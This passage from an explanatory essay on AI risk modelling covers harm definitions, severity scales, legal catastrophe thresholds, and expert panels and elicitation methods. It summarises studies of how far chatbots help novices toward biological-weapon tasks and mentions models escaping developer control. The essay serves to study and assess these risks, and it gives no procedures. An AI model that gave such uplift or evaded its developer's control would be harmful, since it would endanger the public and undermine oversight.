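Engineers and regulators need working definitions of harm before philosophers agree on one. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises the committees that write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Under this definition, an epidemic causes harm, but losing a job interview is not a harm unless the rejection makes the applicant ill. The definition suits machinery and chemicals well, and most of what it covers is visible and measurable. But a company that applied it to a hiring tool could complete a careful safety assessment without considering discrimination.

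In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, analysts first establish which losses the stakeholders would find unacceptable, such as deaths, damage, a leak of private information or the failure of a mission. They then identify the conditions that could lead to each loss, map who or what controls the system, and look for decisions that could produce those conditions. For example, if job applicants name "no human ever reads what I wrote" as a loss, the analysts can trace it to the recruiter's decision to open only the top hundred files. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) includes STPA in its survey of techniques for modelling threats in African countries.

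STPA has no fixed list of harms, so its results depend heavily on whom the analysts ask. An employer asked to name unacceptable losses might mention lawsuits, bad hires and damage to its reputation. These are real losses, but an analysis built only on them could be technically flawless and still leave out harms to job applicants.

Researchers who study bias often distinguish harms of allocation from harms of representation, terms that Kate Crawford popularised in a 2017 lecture. A system causes a harm of allocation when it withholds an opportunity or a resource, such as an interview or a loan. It causes a harm of representation when it demeans, stereotypes or leaves out a group, as an image search for "chief executive" does if it returns only men. A hiring tool can cause both if it ranks women unfairly low and also writes summaries that describe men as decisive and women as supportive. An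 engineer can find the first harm by comparing pass rates, but those rates could be equal even if the summaries still influenced how recruiters see women. A single applicant could not easily show how the summaries had harmed her, which is one reason to ask people in the affected group about them directly.

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes how outside contributors built a taxonomy of harms for AIAAIC, a public database of incidents involving AI and automation. Abercrombie and colleagues thought existing lists of harms mostly served specialists and governments and reflected their creators' goals. More than 25 volunteers answered an open call and met at least every two weeks from June 2023. They surveyed about 50 people, mainly users of the database, and drew on its more than 1,500 incidents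 and issues. They then showed a draft to outside specialists in subjects such as economics, human rights and law. To test the draft, they labelled real incidents separately, compared the results, and revised the definitions where their labels differed. The final taxonomy had nine main categories of harm and 69 subcategories.

Labelling real incidents is a good test of whether different people understand a category in the same way, but it can't show whether the people who suffered those incidents would put them in the same category. Abercrombie and colleagues say that members of the public reviewed the taxonomy, but the users they surveyed came from organisations such as Mozilla and University College London, and an open call attracts people who already follow the subject. The volunteers deliberately concentrated on near-term and documented harms, so their taxonomy has nearly the opposite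 strengths to Guide 51. The taxonomy covers harms that the hiring tool does to people's rights and livelihoods, but it was not meant for an attack that has not happened.

### Ranking harms on one scale

Once modellers have decided what counts as harm, they usually want to know which harms are worst. A severity scale lets them compare an epidemic with a discriminatory hiring tool, but only if somebody has decided how much discrimination is as bad as a given number of deaths.

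Saeri and colleagues needed such a scale for their Delphi study, so they adapted two earlier ones and tested the result with six experts, who thought aloud as they used it. The scale has five levels and covers ten areas of harm. Five areas cover injuries and deaths, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five cover toxic content, unequal treatment, privacy, democracy and people's rights. The table shows three areas, with property damage and financial loss combined because their limits are the same.

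| Level | Physical harm | Property damage or financial loss | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to noticeable bias |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
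| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression worldwide |

The scale puts apartheid-like conditions on the same level as $100 million of property damage, which one large industrial fire could cause. It rates a hiring tool that clearly discriminates as "minor", the same as an accident that severely injures someone. The levels are also so wide that an attack that kills 200 people and one that kills 900,000 are both "severe".

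The researchers acknowledge that the entries on each level might not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to the one million on its level. They ask how many deaths would equal the systematic suppression of voters, but don't claim to know. They also suspect that experts concentrated on whichever area was easiest to quantify. One expert's comment on discrimination supports that suspicion, because the expert estimated lives lost and billions of dollars a year even though the rubric had a column for unequal treatment.

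The scale has a gap too. "Catastrophic" financial loss originally began at $10 billion. The pilot testers thought this was too low, and some risks already cause more damage than that every year, so the researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion. They left the top of "severe" at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. They considered adding another level, but decided it would make the survey more demanding for little gain in precision. They think a proper solution would need a separate Delphi study on the scale.

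The rubric is still useful. Without one, each of the 272 experts would have used a private scale, and nobody could have seen that apartheid and a fire were on the same level. But deciding what to put on each level is a moral judgement, and people who have lived under systematic discrimination might well have made it differently from a research team and six testers.

### Who is missing from the scale

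All ten areas concern people, their institutions and property, or the environment, so animals appear only indirectly. The environmental damage column includes the extinction of species, but if a system caused great suffering to farm animals without endangering any species, that harm would hardly count. Saeri and colleagues accept that their study probably undercounts risks to animals.

The rubric also leaves out AI systems, although AI welfare was one of the 24 risks the experts rated. The researchers told them to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate. Experts found this difficult, and some said their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a view of the risk. One thought it more than 99.999% likely that there was nothing to worry about, but added that if AI systems could suffer, people might instantly cause far more suffering than all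 factory farming. Others worried that people might make bad decisions because they wrongly believed AI systems had feelings. The researchers left the AI welfare results out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

Modellers cannot easily consult animals or AI systems about harm to them. Animals cannot answer a survey, and although an AI system can, its answers would not settle whether it has any interests that could be harmed. Modellers can ask specialists in animal welfare or consciousness, and they can at least state whom their scale leaves out so that readers don't mistake an exclusion for a finding of no harm.

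### One incident under three definitions

Suppose an incident involving an advanced AI model kills 40 people and destroys $5 billion of property in a country whose annual gross domestic product (GDP) is $20 billion.

On the Delphi rubric, 40 deaths are "substantial" and $5 billion of property damage is "severe", but there is no rule for combining the two. If the modellers take the higher level, the incident is severe. To count as catastrophic, the property damage would have to be 20 times greater. That would be five times everything the country produces in a year and quite possibly more than all its property is worth, in which case an incident could destroy every building in the country without reaching the top level for property damage.

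SB 53 sets a much lower bar. It defines a risk as catastrophic if more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured, or if property losses could exceed $1 billion. Forty deaths alone would not meet the first threshold, but 40 deaths and 11 serious injuries would. The $5 billion is enough by itself because the law requires only one of the two thresholds to be met.

The harm must also arise from a single incident, and a frontier model, which the law defines by the amount of computing power used to train it, must contribute to it materially. The model must have done at least one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that was a cyberattack, or would have been murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it; or escaped the control of its developer or user. A biological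 attack carried out with the model's help would probably qualify, but a dam burst caused by engineers following its mistaken advice would not, even if the deaths and damage were the same. The definition also excludes harm from risks that a developer could not have foreseen, however severe.

Ireri and colleagues propose a threshold for African countries, under which a harm is critical if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or hundreds within weeks, or if it causes economic loss and damage equal to at least 5% of a country's GDP. The burst dam's forty deaths are too few, but its damage is five times the economic threshold, which is $1 billion for a country with a GDP of $20 billion. The harm must also be sudden, and it must be one that would not have happened without frontier AI. This causal test is stricter than the one in SB 53, which requires only that the model contribute materially.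 But unlike SB 53, the definition does not limit harms to three listed causes, so the burst dam could qualify.

The incident is therefore severe but not catastrophic on the Delphi rubric, potentially catastrophic under SB 53, and critical under the Africa-centred proposal if the other conditions hold. The example uses a country with a GDP of $20 billion, where the proposal's 5% threshold equals SB 53's $1 billion. In Kenya, whose GDP is about $130 billion, the same damage would be just under 4% of GDP and fall short of the proposal's threshold, whereas SB 53's threshold doesn't depend on where the damage happens.

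Leading AI companies use even higher thresholds. According to Ireri and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI define the gravest harms as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident falls far short of both figures.

### What totals hide

All three definitions use totals, which don't show who bears the loss. The $5 billion might be a few insured factories whose owners can rebuild within two years, or the uninsured homes of 500,000 families, each worth $10,000. Adding up dollars also gives more weight to people who own more, so one house worth $1 million counts as much as a hundred of those homes.

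Totals have the same weakness for the hiring tool, because 1,000 lost interviews can be spread across many people or concentrated on a few. If 1,000 applicants each lose one interview, most will probably find work elsewhere. If every employer in a town buys the same software, 50 people might lose 20 interviews each and stay unemployed for a year.

Modellers who add up effects may also let one person's gain cancel another's loss. An expert in the Delphi study pointed out that some companies would profit from systems that work better for some groups than for others, and asked whether to treat the result as "a wash". Feinberg thought that a single person's interests could at least be added up. Perry disagrees, and gives the example of a taxi passenger who breaks a leg because of the driver's negligence, misses a flight and so escapes a fatal crash. The passenger is better off on balance, but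 on a common-sense view the driver still did harm. Cancelling losses against gains is even harder to defend between different people, because an employer's savings don't help the applicant whom the software rejected.

Definitions of harm can also leave out harms that build up slowly. Ireri and colleagues exclude these, giving the example of 1,000 deaths over a decade, on the grounds that societies can cope with them more easily and that assessing them takes different methods. SB 53 excludes most of them by requiring that the harm come from a single incident. Both exclusions are reasonable for emergencies, but they mean that a hiring tool could reject people unfairly for 20 years without coming near either threshold. Modellers who want to catch such harms need to report the total loss, how many people lose something, how much each loses compared with what they have, and whether the same people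 keep losing. Affected groups can often supply the last of these, since applicants know how many times they have been rejected.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

Ireri and colleagues argue for a relative threshold by comparing the effects of $200 billion of damage in two countries. In Kenya, this would be about one and a half times annual GDP and 20 times the country's foreign reserves, and recovery would probably take decades of international help. In the UK, it would be about 6% of GDP, and the government could borrow what it needed. If a company calls a harm catastrophic only when damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, few African countries could survive a harm that met its threshold. The threshold Ireri and colleagues propose would be about $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy, though they concede that the exact percentage is debatable.

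They don't scale deaths in the same way. They set that part of the threshold by looking at recent atrocities and political crises in African countries, including the killing of hundreds of civilians in the Ethiopian town of Axum in about 24 hours and at least 3,000 deaths over five months in Côte d'Ivoire. Another of their examples, Burundi's 2015 crisis, killed between 700 and 1,000 people over a year by their own figures, so it would probably not qualify. But there is a good reason to use an absolute number, because if the threshold rose with population, a death in Nigeria would count for less than a death in São Tomé.

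Absolute thresholds have practical advantages for financial losses too. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot doesn't know in which country something will go wrong, so it can't tell which GDP to use. Some harms also cross borders. A cyberattack that did $500 million of damage in each of 40 countries with GDPs of $20 billion would cost $20 billion in all, but each country would lose only 2.5% of its GDP. And in a rich country a relative threshold can be very high. A threshold of 5% of GDP would be about $180 billion in the UK, so a disaster that cost $100 billion there would not count.

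Setting a fixed number still involves a value judgment. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a committee of the California State Assembly, and the legislature later lowered it to 50. New York's law uses 100. These choices can influence other states. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, notes in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

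Modellers could use both kinds of threshold and act when a harm crosses either one, for example $1 billion in total or 5% of the GDP of any affected country. The fixed sum would cover damage that spreads across borders or falls on a rich country, and the percentage would cover damage that ruins a poor one. More incidents would then qualify, and a developer would have to take a possible $40 million loss in São Tomé as seriously as a $1 billion loss in California. The fixed sum would also need regular updating, because inflation reduces its real value. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it does not require a review of what counts as catastrophic.

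## Which specialists a threat model needs

Once a company has decided which harms count, it needs people who know how those harms could come about. To find them, it can write out the steps of a scenario, note what the modellers would have to know at each step, and look for people with experience of exactly that. This is more reliable than inviting prominent people from whichever field sounds closest. Virologists, for example, can answer only some of the questions that a deliberate epidemic raises.

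### A panel for biological misuse

In a deliberate biological attack, someone decides to attack, makes a plan, obtains materials, does the laboratory work and releases the pathogen. The disease then spreads while health authorities try to contain it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) calls a sequence like this a "biorisk chain" and recommends that modellers draw on expertise in biology and risk management to study the whole chain, instead of testing only what an AI model knows about biology.

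| Stage | What the modellers need to know | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Who would try this, and with what money, skills and helpers? | Intelligence analysts, historians of weapons programmes |
| Planning | Is the chatbot's advice correct, and does it go beyond what a search engine would find? | Virologists |
| Materials | Which purchases would a supplier refuse or report? | Intelligence analysts, suppliers' security staff |
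| Laboratory work | At which tasks do beginners fail, and could advice help them? | Laboratory practitioners, historians of weapons programmes |
| Spread | How many people would fall ill, and how quickly? | Epidemiologists |
| Response | How soon would anyone notice, and could hospitals cope? | Public-health officials |

A threat model needs AI engineers for every stage where the attacker might use the chatbot. They know how the model behaves with its safeguards off, what other software it can operate, and how much a better-worded request would improve its answers.

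*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected yearly harm from one route of attack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm a successful attempt would do. If an attack has to pass through several stages, P is the product of the chances of getting through each stage, given success at the ones before. The formula helps explain why the panel has to be so mixed, since intelligence analysts probably know most about N, virologists and laboratory practitioners about P, and epidemiologists and public-health officials about h.

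Suppose a chatbot raises a beginner's chance of making a sound plan from 40% to 80%, but only one in a thousand beginners with a sound plan could do the laboratory work. The chance of managing both rises from four to eight in 10,000. A virologist who looked only at the plans could correctly report that the chance of a sound plan had doubled, but would not know that the chance of success was still tiny. The virologist also would not know whether the chatbot had encouraged ten times as many people to try, which would multiply the expected harm by ten even if nobody became more skilled.

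The answers also depend on who the attacker is. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect lone attackers to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, and still to struggle with the physical work. Members of an organised group can pool their skills. An insider at a laboratory can get round checks on who may use its materials, even if the chatbot refuses to help. Governments have less to gain relative to their existing capabilities, though even a small improvement could matter more in their hands. Modellers should therefore decide which attacker they mean before asking a virologist whether the work is difficult.

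Virologists are still essential. A chatbot can give confident advice that would ruin an experiment, and modellers with no training in virology might mistake it for dangerous help. They might also dismiss a dull-looking answer that solves a problem real attempts have failed on.

### Whether lack of skill still stops attackers

The need for a mixed panel is clearest in a long-running dispute about tacit knowledge. The two sides disagree about whether a beginner with perfect instructions would still fail for lack of practice. If instructions alone are enough, a chatbot could remove one of the main obstacles to an attack.

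Much of the evidence that skill was a barrier comes from history. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that written instructions were not enough to move a process from one laboratory to another. When Soviet managers set up a new plant in Kazakhstan in the 1980s, they sent experienced staff as well as documents, but the plant still took years to work as intended. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several members with scientific training, including a former graduate student in virology. Its biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody, as far as anyone knows, and most of the people it killed died from nerve gas.

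A historian could add that these programmes had other problems. Secrecy kept scientists from asking colleagues for help, and managers punished bad news or changed their minds, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from a lack of skill. The people involved also had no instructional videos or chatbots. Seth Donoughe, a scientist at the pandemic-prevention non-profit SecureBio, told TIME that he was a "little nervous" because almost anyone could now consult a non-judgemental AI expert in virology.

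Some researchers think the barrier is overstated. Chan and colleagues describe an argument that tests with beginners understate the risk. It comes from an analysis that found the newest models can accurately guide a user through recreating a known virus. A beginner might still fail with accurate guidance, but the finding weakens the argument that only experienced scientists have the necessary knowledge.

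### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. According to TIME, researchers at SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC created it in consultation with virologists. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the test. Virologists who had PhDs or were studying for them wrote and reviewed the 322 questions. Each question sets out a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, followed by four to ten statements. Test-takers score on a question only if they select every true statement and no false ones.

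Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. The score is low partly because they had to judge every statement in a question correctly to get credit for it. Someone who judged each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a question with seven statements right only about one time in five.

When the test came out in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the virologists' average. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to selected organisations in June 2026. It scored about 54% and beat every human expert who had taken the test, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% in September. Its score rises to 63.11% if the questions it refused for safety reasons count as correct.

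The virologists worked alone, but a laboratory scientist with a problem would normally ask colleagues. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) announced a $37,000 grant to find out how well groups of experts do. Groups would be a fairer comparison if the modellers want to know whether a chatbot can replace a team.

A written test also can't cover all tacit knowledge. For another set of questions on tacit knowledge, OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific chose facts so obscure that an outsider would have to know people in the field or track down researchers who had published in it. Knowledge like this is tacit only because nobody has published it, and a chatbot could pass it on in a sentence. But it takes practice to judge whether cells look healthy, or to keep your hands steady enough not to contaminate a sample. Both sides of the dispute may be partly right,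 since chatbots can supply many unpublished tips but not the practice.

Astra's results are uneven even on written questions. It scored 48.44% on questions about mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, where a human expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. On open-ended questions about well-known published procedures, it scored 41.36%, while an expert at the same percentile scored 54%.

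### The trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put beginners in a laboratory to test whether advice can make up for a lack of practice. The study took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

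The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a virus that does not cause disease. The participants had no instructions and had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the results did not know who had used a chatbot.

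Three of the tasks made up the main test. Four people with chatbots (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without them (6.6%), so the trial found no sign that chatbots helped people finish. The chatbot group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The chatbot group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked.

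Hong and colleagues later pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that a chatbot makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so a chatbot might slightly reduce a beginner's chance of success or more than double it.

So few people finished the main test that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, kept the tasks separate and simplified some of them. An attacker would have none of this help. But the participants had only four hours of training in using the models, which have improved since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

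The trial also tested what specialists know about beginners. After consulting experts and running a pilot, the researchers expected far more people to finish than did. They also expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet over half of those with only the internet managed it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, which suggests people can learn some of what a mentor would teach from videos. An eminent virologist who learned these techniques 20 years ago may have forgotten which were hard and may not know which have become easier. A technician who trains new students every autumn would probably make better predictions.

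Practitioners can notice errors in a chatbot's advice that someone reading it at a desk could easily miss. In a smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had a chatbot succeeded at the first attempt, as did one of the five who had none. Ten people are far too few to establish a difference, and staff helped those who got stuck. But while preparing the study, the researchers saw an early version of the chatbot repeatedly tell volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button.

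### Whether the concern ran ahead of the evidence

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research in early 2025 and concluded that the evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. They found four published studies of whether chatbots help people plan an attack. One, with students at MIT, had no comparison group. The research organisation RAND tested 45 people and OpenAI tested 100, and neither found a statistically significant benefit over using the internet. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without saying whether it was statistically significant. All four studies looked at information and planning, and Peppin and colleagues noted that nobody had studied how better information affects the later stages of an attack. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

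That was a fair criticism of the evidence, though small studies that find no effect can't rule one out, and Peppin and colleagues did not claim that future models would be safe. Their point about information is now out of date. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which beginners did eight sets of biological tasks on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Peppin and colleagues' point about the later stages has held up better, because the trial with 153 novices found a much smaller effect in the laboratory.

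Companies and researchers have drawn different conclusions from this mixed evidence. OpenAI says that its models may give beginners meaningful help, and it applies stricter safeguards to Astra as a precaution. It accepts that laboratory studies could change its assessment. Anterola and colleagues tried in July 2026 to derive a numerical threshold for biological risk and concluded that the evidence was still too limited.

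Automation may also change the dispute before anyone settles it. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which an AI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. If robots can do more of the manual work, a beginner's lack of manual skill will matter less, and the panel will need somebody who runs automated laboratories.

### A panel for the hiring tool

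The same method produces a very different panel for the hiring tool. The steps are deciding what makes a good employee, training the software, ranking the applicants and rejecting most of them.

Social scientists can question the employer's idea of a good employee. An occupational psychologist could assess whether past hiring decisions or managers' ratings of staff were closely related to how well people did the job. A sociologist might ask about people who read the advertisement and decided not to apply, since they don't appear in the data. AI engineers can investigate what the software has learned. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool that had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

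Suppose half the 2,000 applicants are women, and the top hundred contains 40 women and 60 men, so the software has shortlisted 4% of the women and 6% of the men. A statistician could work out that if sex made no difference to the ranking, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in 20. At a small firm with ten female and ten male applicants, the software might shortlist two women and three men. The ratio between the two rates is the same, but the modellers can learn nothing from it, because five places can't be divided more evenly. The statistician would want results from many more vacancies before drawing any conclusions about that firm.

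A discrimination lawyer would ask whether the same figures suggest unlawful discrimination. US federal guidelines generally treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's, with allowances for small numbers. The women's rate at the larger firm is two-thirds of the men's, which is below that threshold. The firm has not necessarily broken the law, because it may be able to show that its criteria are needed for the job. A lawyer in another country would apply different tests.

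Recruiters know what happens after the software ranks applicants. They could tell the modellers whether anyone ever overrules the ranking, or whether managers phone to ask for someone who would "fit in". They also know the rules of thumb behind the past decisions the software learned from, such as treating a gap in a CV as a bad sign.

### What an ethicist can and cannot supply

Suppose that 300 of the men and 200 of the women have the experience the job requires, and that everyone on the shortlist has it. The software has then shortlisted one in five experienced applicants of each sex. The modellers will find that it treats men and women equally if they compare experienced applicants, but not if they compare all applicants.

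The modellers can't determine from statistics alone which comparison is fair, but an ethicist can explain the assumptions behind each. If they compare only experienced applicants, they treat the gap in experience as a given, even if employers like this one created it by passing women over in the past. Comparing all applicants may mean expecting one employer to make up for a gap that arose elsewhere. The ethicist can also separate disagreements about values from disagreements about facts, so that the panel asks a sociologist why fewer women have the experience, and a lawyer and a recruiter whether the job needs it.

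But an ethicist can't supply those facts and has no special authority to decide the moral question for the applicants. Modellers can't test a moral judgement in a laboratory as they can a virologist's prediction, and two competent ethicists may disagree after hearing every argument. A company with only one ethicist on its panel may be tempted to present that person's opinion as the ethical answer. It would do better to ask the ethicist for the best case on each side and a list of the value judgements in its threat model.

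The biological panel needs an ethicist too. A chatbot that refuses more questions will obstruct more students and scientists, and someone has to ask how much obstruction a given reduction in risk is worth. An ethicist can make that trade-off explicit, but will need virologists and AI engineers to estimate both the obstruction and the reduction in risk.

### Practising a field and talking about it

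Specialists who cannot understand one another will give the modellers only separate opinions. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), distinguish two kinds of expertise relevant to this problem. People with contributory expertise can practise a field, as a virologist does by running experiments. People with interactional expertise can talk fluently with practitioners without being able to do the work themselves.

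Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, but could not have done their research. In an experiment that Nature reported in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same questions about the subject, and nine other researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins.

Collins and Evans had earlier applied the distinction to the Cumbrian sheep farmers. The farmers had contributory expertise in hill farming, but the government's scientists lacked the interactional expertise to discuss it properly with them.

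The two abilities suit different jobs on a panel. Identifying where beginners fail takes someone who has worked at a bench, preferably alongside beginners. Someone who can talk to both virologists and AI engineers may be better at chairing the discussion and noticing when they use the same word for different things. Modellers can easily mistake one ability for the other. A policy specialist who has attended biosecurity meetings for ten years may sound like a virologist but not know how often experiments fail. A chatbot that scores high on the Virology Capabilities Test can likewise give answers a practitioner would accept, though it has never done lab work.

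### The shortage of people who know both fields

At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts, participants said that specialists with deep knowledge of their own field are scarce, and that those who also understand AI development are scarcer still. They thought that meaningful estimates need people with both kinds of knowledge. The workshop was itself an example of the problem, since its participants came from AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance but not biology, even though the paper covers biological weapons.

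The shortage is worst for the most specialised questions. Another SecureBio test, World-Class Bio, covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world hold, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it. A company that wanted an independent check of the model's answers might have very few people to call. Jackson and colleagues expect a working knowledge of AI to become more common, which should ease the shortage. For now, the simplest remedy is to pair a specialist with an engineer and give them time to learn from each other. A virologist who has spent a week using the model will ask better questions than one who has read a summary of its test scores.

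Appendix 3.4 of the EU's Code of Practice also says that teams evaluating a model should combine technical expertise in AI with expertise in the relevant risk. The qualifications it suggests are only indicative, so a company may choose people without them. One option is relevant work experience, so a laboratory technician or a recruiter with no publications could qualify. But the suggestions apply to people who test models, so a company could follow them and still have its scenarios written by people with no experience of laboratories or personnel departments.

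### Experts' conflicts of interest

With so few people to choose from, modellers will often have to consult someone who has a stake in the answer. The advisory board for the trial with 153 novices included one representative each from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, and Sentinel Bio. Both organisations helped fund the trial, and the board authorised its publication. Hong and colleagues disclose this and say the funders had no authority over the design. They also registered their plans in advance and hid from the people judging the results which participants had used a chatbot. These precautions would have made it hard for anyone to influence the outcome.

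The sceptics have interests too. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* has several authors who worked for Cohere or Mistral AI, companies that might face lighter obligations if regulators worried less about biology. SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, has the opposite incentive, because it is likely to attract more funding when people take the threat seriously. It also relies on AI companies for early access to their models. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it kept control of its methods but had to take OpenAI's word that the version it received was representative of the one OpenAI would release. SecureBio has published the principles it follows as an independent evaluator, so outsiders can at least check its conduct against them.

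A small pool of experts can also have shared blind spots, even without any conflict of interest. Gryphon Scientific took part in three of the four early studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed, and helped write OpenAI's questions on tacit knowledge. If its staff misjudged what beginners find difficult, the same mistake could appear in several studies that look independent.

Modellers can ask each expert to declare employers, funders and clients, then publish the answers and choose people whose interests differ. Excluding everyone with an interest would leave some panels almost empty. For the hiring tool, they could consult one lawyer who defends employers and another who represents rejected applicants. They should not let the software's seller choose the only statistician. A recruiter whose past decisions were used to train the software has a reason to defend them, but may also be the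 only person who remembers how the firm made them.

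## Turning expert judgement into estimates

Experts can seldom look up the numbers needed for a threat model. Nobody has counted how many people would try to start an epidemic with a chatbot's help, or how many would succeed, so modellers have to rely on judgement. If they ask around the table, the answer may depend on who speaks first or who has the most impressive job. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' judgements, often as probabilities. It has several versions, which can produce very different answers from the same experts.

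### Delphi studies

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual steps. The experts read the same briefing, and each writes down an estimate and the reasons for it without seeing anyone else's. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the numbers and the main arguments, including those from experts whose estimates are far from the rest. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle.

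Suppose five experts estimate how many beginners in a hundred could complete a harmless laboratory task, and they answer 2, 5, 10, 20 and 60. The summary shows that the expert who said 60 had imagined a beginner with a mentor. The facilitator explains that there is no mentor, and that expert lowers their estimate to 15, so the range narrows for a good reason. But the expert who said 2 may also move up to 8 because it is uncomfortable to disagree with everyone else, and that expert may have been the only one of the five who had taught beginners.

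Anonymity helps a technician disagree with a professor, but people still move towards the panel's average. Lorenz and Fritz re-analysed a study of ransomware in which a measure of the spread among human experts fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds, although the experts rarely gave the average as a reason for changing their minds. Agreement at the end of a Delphi study is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

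The method is also slow and expensive. A study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. US regulators needed several hundred experts and several years to produce a 1990 report on the risk of severe accidents at five nuclear plants.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi process that researchers have used in environmental risk assessment and political science. The experts make their own estimates, discuss them with one another and revise them, and the analysts then combine the revised figures. The main difference from a classic Delphi study is that the experts talk directly, so they can find out within minutes that they have understood a question differently.

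The protocol also has experts give four numbers for each quantity, which are a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. This is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people asked for a 90% range usually make it too narrow. The analysts can then convert everyone's range to the same level of confidence. For example, a virologist might give a best guess of 10%, bounds of 5% and 30%, and a confidence of 60%. To get an 80% range, the analysts multiply the distance from the best guess to each bound by 80/60, which gives bounds of about 3% and 37%.

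Neither procedure can remove a bias that all the experts share. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, highly publicised failure and too little to common problems that get little attention. If everyone on the panel has read the same news story, discussing it may make them more confident without making their estimates more accurate.

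### Cooke's method

Analysts who use Delphi or IDEA often give every expert's final answer equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed giving more weight to experts who do well on a test. The analysts write perhaps 20 questions from the experts' field whose answers the analysts know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four intervals, which should contain about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers if the expert's probabilities are sound.

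The calibration score C measures how closely the results match those shares. With n questions, it is

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2n Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)),

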